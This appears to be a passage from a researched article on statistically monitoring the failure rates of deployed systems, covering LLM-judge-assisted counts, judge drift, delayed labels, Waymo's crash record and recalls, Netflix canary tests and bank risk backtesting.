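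Merad and colleagues tested GLIDE's monitor on simulated streams of 50 batches, each with 500 answers, of which 50 had human scores. They ran each scenario 250 times. In the first scenario, the failure rate stayed constant below the threshold. They counted the runs in which a method's lower bound ever rose above the true rate, which is a stricter test than counting false alarms. An operator who calculated a new ordinary interval for each batch would have exceeded the error budget before the 50th batch. GLIDE's monitor stayed within the budget throughout, with or without the judge's scores. In the second scenario, the failure rate suddenly rose. The monitor detected more of these rises, and sooner, when it used the judge's scores.

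An earlier test, GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring*, used 250 streams of 100 batches. Each batch had 160 answers, 40 of them scored by humans. The true failure rate was 30%, the threshold was 35%, and the method was allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm. The monitor raised almost no false alarms. By our rough calculation, computing a new ordinary interval for each batch would have caused a false alarm in about two thirds of the streams. A monitor with a false alarm rate so far below its limit is safe, but it takes longer than necessary to detect a failure rate above the threshold.

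The delay can be long. GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an assistant for 50 weeks, with 100 conversations a week and human scores for 20 of them. The hallucination threshold and the error budget are both 30%. While the true rate stayed at 28%, ordinary weekly intervals raised false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, but the monitor raised none. In a second stream, the rate began to climb after week 15 and, by our calculation, passed 30% in week 18. The running average passed 30% in week 25, and the monitor raised an alarm in week 38, when almost 55% of conversations contained a hallucination.

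### Why a judge saves little when failures are rare

The failure rates in these tests would be unacceptable in most services. The monitor that Merad and colleagues tested relies on a normal approximation, and they recommend at least 50 human scores per batch. If 1 in 10,000 answers fails, only about one batch in 200 has a failure among its 50 human scores, so the approximation is useless. Using an empirical-Bernstein bound with the corrected scores avoids this approximation, but rare failures cause two further problems for any method.

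Even a good judge's scores correlate weakly with rare failures. Suppose a judge detects 80% of failures and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 good answers. If 1 in 10,000 answers fails, more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong, and the correlation is only about 0.24. Adding the judge's scores to a random sample of human scores then helps at most as much as collecting about 6% more human scores, however many answers the judge scores.

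People can remove the wrong flags by checking every flagged answer, as in the example with 160 failures per million, but this doesn't find the failures that the judge passes. In that example, people checked 9,990 passed answers and found one failure. Based on that one failure, an ordinary 95% interval for the number expected in such a sample runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. Each failure in the sample represents 100 among all the passed answers. Adding the failures found among the flagged answers gives a total of anywhere from about 60 to 620 failures per million answers. The range is this wide even though people checked almost 11,000 answers and the judge scored a million.

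If people check m randomly chosen passed answers and find no failure, the rule of three bounds the failure rate among passed answers at about 3/m. To certify a total failure rate below 1 in 100,000, they therefore have to check at least 300,000 passed answers, the same number they would have to check without a judge.

No formula can remove the need for human checks of the answers a judge passes. A judge might catch every failure in one service, while in another it also passes some failures, at a rate of 1 in 100,000. Its scores would look the same in both, so only human checks of passed answers can distinguish the two services. The rule of three applies to those checks as if there were no judge.

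Checking doubtful answers more often does not change the limit either. Suppose people check 10% of the answers on which the judge is unsure and 0.1% of the rest. Because all the missed failures could be among the rest, the strict bound after N answers without a recorded failure is about 3/(0.001N), so reaching a threshold of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300 million answers.

An operator who already knew that the judge catches at least 90% of failures would need far less human work. The judge could screen about 333,000 answers, and people would check only the flagged ones. If none of those was a failure, the operator could issue the certificate. But the operator also needs evidence for the 90% figure. If the judge catches all 29 failures in a sample, the operator can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of similar failures. The sample must be drawn at random from the service's real failures,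 and the operator cannot use the judge to find them, because that would leave out the ones it misses. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, people would have to read about 2.9 million answers to find 29 failures. Making up failures for testing takes less work, but the operator then has to assume that the judge catches real ones equally often.

The operator can base an alarm on only the failures that the judge flags and a person confirms. These are all real failures, and any that the judge misses could only make the total higher. In the example, people would read 1,000 answers a day instead of a million. If the judge catches 80% of failures, a failure rate of ten times the threshold still gives a confirmed rate of eight times the threshold.

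### When the judge changes

Judges also change, since many operators rent one from another company, which may replace the model without notice. If people check a fresh random sample in every batch, the correction remains valid because the sample includes the new judge's errors. It fails if the operator corrects today's scores with last month's sample. According to Merad and colleagues, the most common violation of the method's assumptions is that the checked answers differ from the unchecked ones, typically because people checked the sample earlier.

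Some operators treat a strong judge's scores as the truth and collect no fresh human scores. When the judge's scores fall, they cannot tell whether the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of 200 anchors, which are items that people have already scored. After every five live items, the current judge scores one anchor chosen at random. Changes in the product cannot affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

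A gambler bets that the average gap has moved away from its starting value. In one of Li's two data sets, the judge gives each item five scores, for qualities such as correctness and coherence. Each score could rise or fall, so there are ten separate bets. With an error budget of 10%, the anchor alarm goes off when any of the ten reaches a wealth of 100. A second alarm detects a fall in the product's scores. The method attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or follows the product alarm within a set number of items, and to the product otherwise.

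Li tested the method on ratings of assistants' replies (HelpSteer2) and of summaries (TL;DR), running each case 60 times. Each stream had 1,200 items, and any change to the judge came at item 300. Two of the changes were real. One replaced the original judge with a newer Gemini model, whose scores were higher by at most 0.07 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The other gave the original model stricter instructions. The third change was an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores. The table gives the share of runs in which the anchor alarm detected the change and the median delay in items.

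| Change to the judge | Replies: detected, delay | Summaries: detected, delay |
|---|---|---|
| Newer, more lenient model | 97%, 498 | 83%, 555 |
| Stricter instructions | 97%, 370 | 100%, 205 |
| Artificial drop | 97%, 120 | 100%, 140 |

The anchor alarm raised a false alarm in 3% of streams in which nothing changed. Li compared it with a rolling z-test, which Li describes as standard practice in industry. The z-test repeats an ordinary 5% test on the most recent anchor scores each time a new one arrives. It raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams of replies and 67% of the unchanged streams of summaries. When the judge did change, the z-test raised alarms sooner, but its first alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 runs with replies and 10 of 60 with summaries.

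A delay of 498 items corresponds to about 100 anchor scores, so the method needs few extra judgements. But using too few anchors can lead to a wrong diagnosis, which is worse than a slow alarm. With 50 anchors and one anchor score per 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the artificial drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs with replies and 58 of 60 with summaries. The product alarm also used the changed judge's scores, and it went off long before the anchor alarm.

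With 200 anchors and the stricter instructions, the method wrongly attributed the fault to the product in 29 of 120 runs with replies when it waited 50 items for an anchor alarm. When it waited 300 items, it did so in 10 of 120 runs with replies and in none with summaries. In half of these runs, the product had also become worse, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. An operator who receives this verdict can therefore conclude only that the judge's scores are no longer reliable, not that the product is fine.

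The anchors would need a different mix of answers to protect a count of rare failures, because a change that makes a judge miss more failures hardly affects its average score on ordinary answers. If every anchor is a known failure, a fall in the judge's recognition rate from 90% to 70% can show up after about 20 anchor scores on average, by the formula for Wald's test. Even then, the anchors only test for known kinds of failure. Li adds that the human scores can go out of date and that a change limited to one topic is harder to detect, because the anchors cover all topics together.

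### Labels that arrive late

In some services, nobody can score an answer immediately. A bank that approves a fraudulent payment learns of the fraud only when the customer complains. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their alarm to work even when labels arrive late and in batches, and Ao and colleagues extend their confidence sequences to delayed reviews. These methods keep the error guarantee, but they cannot remove the delay. If labels take 30 days, a certificate describes the service as it was a month ago. If the failure rate of our assistant jumps to 1 in 1,000, users see about 30,000 failures before the first relevant label arrives. With immediate scores, a restarted test could raise the alarm in about 20 minutes.

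Late labels can also bias the count. Customers may report a fraud within days, while the bank considers a payment good only after a month without a complaint. Counting only labelled payments makes recent fraud look too common, while counting every unlabelled payment as good makes it look too rare. For a certificate, the safe rule is to wait the full month for every payment and then score the payments in their original order. For an alarm with a constant betting fraction, the bank can count each confirmed fraud immediately and treat pending payments as good, because later corrections can only increase the gambler's wealth.

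While they wait for the true outcomes, many operators monitor the inputs and the model's own scores. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this on about 590,000 card transactions with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. The monitoring detected every change that affected the inputs, but none of the changes in which the inputs stayed the same and different transactions became fraudulent. Fraudsters have a reason to cause this second kind of change, since they try to make their payments look ordinary.

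### Monitoring without any labels

In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) study models that keep adjusting to new data after release, when no correct labels are available. Their monitor flags an answer if the model's uncertainty (1 minus the probability it gives to its most likely answer) is above a cutoff. They set the cutoff on labelled data from before release and recalculate it on the same data whenever the model changes.

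A flagged answer may be correct, and an unflagged one may be wrong. The failure rate in use is therefore

$$\text{share flagged}-\text{share flagged but correct}+\text{share unflagged but wrong}.$$

Without labels, the operator can see only the first term. Schirmer and colleagues replace the missing labels with an assumption about the other two: on average, the share flagged but correct in use is no larger than it was before release, plus the share unflagged but wrong in use. It follows that

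$$\text{failure rate in use}\ \ge\ \text{share flagged in use}-\text{share flagged but correct before release}.$$

The operator can estimate the share of answers the monitor flags now and the share it needlessly flagged before release, and raise an alarm when a lower bound on the difference is too high. If the monitor needlessly flagged 5% of answers before release and now flags 20%, the failure rate is at least 15%.

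This assumption is weaker than requiring the model's stated probabilities to be accurate. The uncertainty only has to separate right answers from wrong ones well enough, and keep doing so as conditions change. But checking this requires labels. Suppose new users phrase easy questions in an unfamiliar way, and the model becomes less certain but still answers almost all of them correctly. If 18% of answers are now flagged but correct and only 2% are wrong, the bound of 15% is false, and so is any alarm based on it.

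Confident mistakes cause the opposite problem. They don't violate the assumption, but they also don't raise the share of outputs flagged, so the bound stays low and the method raises no alarm. Because the method gives only a lower bound on the failure rate, it can never certify that the rate is below a given limit.

Some failures cannot be detected without labels. Suppose tax law changes, but a tax assistant keeps receiving the same questions and giving the same answers with the same uncertainty. Many of the answers are now wrong, but a monitor that uses only the questions, answers and uncertainty has the same chance of raising an alarm as if the law had not changed.

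A few correct labels can let a monitor detect a rise in errors that a label-free monitor misses. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* also compares the methods on images with gradually increasing noise, where the true error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The label-free monitor of Schirmer and colleagues never raised an alarm. The prediction-powered monitor, given one correct label for every 15 unlabelled images, raised one at about step 760, and its guarantee did not depend on any assumption about the quality of the other labels.

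## Records from systems in service

Driverless cars have the fullest public record of any AI system in everyday use. US rules require their operators to report even minor crashes, so counting failures does not depend on a judge's grading or a sample of checked outputs. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its record with ordinary 95% confidence intervals rather than anytime-valid ones. The best-documented use of anytime-valid monitoring is at Netflix, where engineers use it to test software releases.

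### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (55 fewer), 82% fewer in which an airbag opened in any vehicle (357 fewer), and 82% fewer with any reported injury (841 fewer). We calculate from these figures that Waymo had 3 serious crashes, 80 airbag crashes and 183 injury crashes.

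Waymo's mileage is almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than American drivers. But Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison in the areas where it operates.

The human figures come from police reports, which miss many crashes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human benchmark for injury crashes, but not the other two. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

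An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, and Waymo had the higher rate in only one of the four cities, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

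### The same record as a confidence sequence

Waymo released the first version of its public data in September 2024 (Waymo, 2025) and has updated the comparison regularly since then. It reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes at 170 million miles and a 94% reduction at 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026). Each update is another look at the same growing record, but the published intervals are exact intervals for a single planned look. With ten equally spaced looks, the chance that at least one such interval is wrong is about 19%.

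To get a confidence sequence, let x be Waymo's number of crashes, E the number expected of human drivers over the same miles, and θ Waymo's crash rate divided by the human rate. We treat the human rate as known, which is a reasonable simplification because the human data cover billions of miles, and Waymo shows that the interval hardly changes once the human data exceed 100 million miles. If θ is constant, x follows a Poisson distribution with mean θE.

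As in Robbins's mixture, a gambler spreads the starting money over all possible ratios, here with weights that shrink exponentially as the ratio grows. Betting against a candidate θ then leads to a wealth of

$$K(\theta)=\frac{x!\;e^{\theta E}}{(E+1)^{x+1}\,\theta^{x}},$$

and the interval contains every θ for which this is below 20. For serious crashes, x is 3 and E is about 58. The table gives the results as reductions from the human rate.

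| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% | 77% to 99.7% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% | 74% to 88% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% | 77% to 87% |

The conclusion that Waymo has fewer serious crashes than human drivers does not change. The gambler who bets against equal rates has a wealth of about 7 × 10¹⁸. But the ordinary interval supports a claim of at least an 80% reduction, while the confidence sequence does not. The gambler who bets against a reduction of exactly 80% has a wealth of only about 7. Waymo would need to drive about 38 million more miles without a serious crash to raise it to 20, which would take around ten weeks at its current pace of about 4 million miles a week.

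We chose the weights after seeing the results, but a real user would have to fix them before the first mile. Other sensible weights give similar answers. For example, putting more weight on low ratios raises the lower end from 77% to about 79%.

The calculation also assumes that θ has stayed constant, but Waymo's data combine all its software releases. A constant bet avoids this assumption because the gambler's wealth depends only on the number of crashes and the total expected so far. If the gambler always bets that the true rate is a tenth of the candidate rate, the one-sided 95% bound on the expected number of serious crashes is 11. This bound implies an average reduction of at least 81%, even if the rate varied between releases.

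For injury crashes, adjusting for unreported human crashes changes the estimated reduction by 8 percentage points. This is a larger effect than that of the confidence sequence, which lets Waymo check the data repeatedly but lowers the guaranteed reduction by about 2 points.

Results for single cities are much less certain. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, which its table lists as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate there could still be about 1.6 times the human rate.

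### Failures that the crash record leaves out

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven relatively few miles on freeways. Its most publicized failures of 2026 happened on freeways and caused no crashes.

Waymo described the first group in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix. Five more such events occurred on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo paused freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

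*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. One car also drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country.

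Waymo then issued two recalls, each apparently covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one concerned closed freeway lanes and that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic, and Waymo had completed the software update for it on 6 November.

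It is hard to tell whether the June update helped. The 13 entries in spring came within 38 days, and the 11 in autumn within 40. The cars may have approached very different numbers of closed lanes in the two periods, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without those numbers. To test such a repair, an operator needs to record the closures that cars handled correctly as well as the ones they drove into.

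All 13 entries in the 38 days fell on just three days, probably because several cars met the same closure. If each of those three days counts as one failure, the operator needs about 38 clean days to show that the rate has fallen. If the 13 entries had been independent and reflected the true rate, about nine clean days would have been enough.

Another software repair is in doubt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that some cars had stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after that update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

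### Software releases at Netflix

Lindon, a statistician at Netflix, described the company's canary tests in 2026. Netflix first sends a new version of its software to a small, randomly chosen group of devices. Engineers compare it with the old version on measurements such as loading time, response time and the number of playback interruptions. If the new version does worse, they abort the release before it reaches everyone else.

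*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) showed how to monitor these measurements continuously while limiting the chance of a false alarm, and illustrated the method with two cases from Netflix. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments*, from the same year, applied confidence sequences to the delay before a video starts. Adjusting for predictable differences between users clearly shortened the canary tests. Lindon's 2026 account does not report how many releases the alarms have stopped or how many alarms were false.

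A canary test largely avoids the problem of changing conditions because it splits traffic randomly between the old and new versions, so a busy evening that causes more errors affects both. Lindon and Malek use this idea in sequential tests for counts of events such as software errors. Suppose the new version receives 1% of the traffic. If both versions fail at the same rate, each failure has a 1% chance of coming from the new version, however high the failure rate is that day. The gambler can therefore bet that the new version's share of failures is higher than 1% without knowing the failure rate.

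One canary test may track hundreds of measurements, so some are likely to look bad by chance. Lindon recommends e-BH, which keeps the expected share of false findings among the flagged measurements at or below a chosen limit, α. With m measurements, it finds the largest number k for which the k highest e-values are all at least m/(kα), and flags those k. With 200 measurements and α at 5%, a measurement flagged alone must have an e-value of at least 4,000, but ten can be flagged together if each has an e-value of at least 400. The limit holds even if the measurements are strongly related, as loading time and response time are likely to be.

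### Banks' risk forecasts

Banks forecast their possible losses every day, and the forecasts help determine how much capital they must hold. A common forecast, Value-at-Risk, is a loss the bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Regulators can check it by counting the days with larger losses. The share of such days is a failure rate with a threshold of 1%.

With one observation per trading day, evidence builds up slowly. If losses exceed the forecast on 2% of days, the lower bound for sequential tests implies that a test with a 5% error budget takes at least 765 trading days on average, or about three years, to raise an alarm. If losses exceed it on 5% of days, the minimum average is about 73 trading days.

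Current international rules use a different measure, Expected Shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days. It reflects the size of losses as well as their frequency. Ruodu Wang, Qiuqi Wang and Johanna Ziegel developed a method for monitoring it called e-backtesting. The method converts each day's loss and forecasts into an e-value, and a gambler bets that the bank has underestimated its risk.

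For forecasts about the worst 2.5% of days, let v be the forecast Value-at-Risk, s the forecast Expected Shortfall and x the day's loss. One suitable e-value is

$$e=\frac{\max(x-v,\,0)}{0.025\,(s-v)}.$$

The e-value has an expected value of 1 if both forecasts are right. If v is 2% and s is 2.5%, any loss up to 2% gives an e-value of zero, while a loss of 4% gives 160. A gambler who stakes 1% of their wealth each day loses the stake when the loss is 2% or less, but multiplies their wealth by 2.59 when the loss is 4%.

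Wang suggests that a regulator could respond in stages, first monitoring a bank more closely, then investigating it, and finally rejecting its forecasts. A test on daily returns of the NASDAQ share index from 2005 to 2021 used wealth thresholds of 2, 5 and 10. By Ville's inequality, the chances of ever reaching these thresholds by mistake are at most 50%, 20% and 10%, so reaching the first is only a weak warning.

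Two simple forecasting methods failed decisively within months of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Two methods that allowed for more extreme losses lasted longer but eventually failed too. Only a deliberately cautious forecast, 10% above that of the best method, passed. The test used historical data, and Wang does not report that any regulator has adopted the method.

### Language models and new versions

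Lindon mentions that companies have started to include a judge's scores of AI outputs among the measurements in canary tests. When the two versions' outputs are equally good, the judge can cause a false alarm if it gives the new version lower scores because of its style, but not if it makes the same mistakes with both versions.

Suppose the old version of our assistant fails once in 10,000 answers and the new one receives 1% of the traffic. With correct scores and a well-chosen bet, the gambler needs about eight days on average to detect that the new version fails twice as often. By then, the new version has caused about eight more failures than the old one would have. A tenfold rise in the failure rate takes about five hours to detect.

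Certifying that the new version fails less than once in 10,000 answers takes three days at 1% of the traffic if nothing fails.

A developer that publishes a failure rate for real traffic should also say what it counted as a failure, how many outputs people checked, how they chose those outputs and which versions produced them. Suppose people check 10,000 randomly chosen answers and find no failures. The rate is then below about 3 in 10,000, so a system that gives a million answers a day could still fail up to about 300 times a day. Results from test scenarios cannot replace a random sample of real traffic, because the tester decides how often each kind of request appears.

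Each new version restarts the count, as a repair does. Daniels and Tudor allow an exception if engineers can justify why the change does not invalidate the earlier data.

An operator may be able to apply the old version's record to a new version by showing that the two behave almost identically. The operator can run both versions on the same past requests and compare the answers automatically. If they differ on a share d of requests, the new version's failure rate is at most the old rate plus d, because in the worst case every changed answer fails. To certify a rate below 1 in 10,000, the operator could show that the old rate and d are each below 1 in 20,000. With half of the error budget for each, this takes about 74,000 correct answers from the old version and 74,000 identical pairs. A person has to score only the old version's answers.

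This works for a small change to a filter, if future requests resemble past ones. It is little use for a retrained language model, which may word almost every answer differently. The operator could instead assume that the new version fails at most twice as often as the old one, but would need evidence for that assumption from outside the old record.

Waymo combines data from its releases because dividing the miles among them would make the comparison with human drivers less precise. It decides whether a release is ready by other means, including simulation and a structured safety argument. Even so, at 4 million miles a week and Waymo's past injury rate, it takes less than three days on average to show that a new release has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For serious crashes, it takes about three and a half weeks if none occurs.

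Showing that a release is not much worse than the previous ones takes far longer. To rule out a doubling of Waymo's own rate of serious crashes, a release would have to drive about 135 million miles without a serious crash, which takes eight months. Waymo completed the software updates for its school bus, construction zone and traffic officer recalls in November 2025, June 2026 and November 2026. These updates were about seven and four months apart, so the first two versions were out of date before they could have driven that far.

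### Numerical limits in standards

IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets numerical failure rates at four levels, though it was not written specifically for AI. For software that acts only on demand, the strictest level is a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. For existing software, the standard suggests 300,000 uses without a failure for 95% confidence (reproduced in Daniels and Tudor), or about seven hours of our assistant's traffic.

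Software that runs continuously needs much more evidence. A non-binding annex suggests 3 million hours without a dangerous failure for the lowest level, 30 million for the next, and 3 billion for the strictest. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have taken about 11 million hours at an average of 25 miles per hour. That would be enough for the lowest level, but only if a single version had driven all those miles without a dangerous failure.

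DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets levels of care for the development process and warns safety assessors not to treat those levels as failure rates. Some companies want regulators to accept a long record of use as evidence for software not developed to such a standard. According to Daniels and Tudor, the American and European bodies that write aviation standards have asked a joint committee to draft guidance on when such a record should count.
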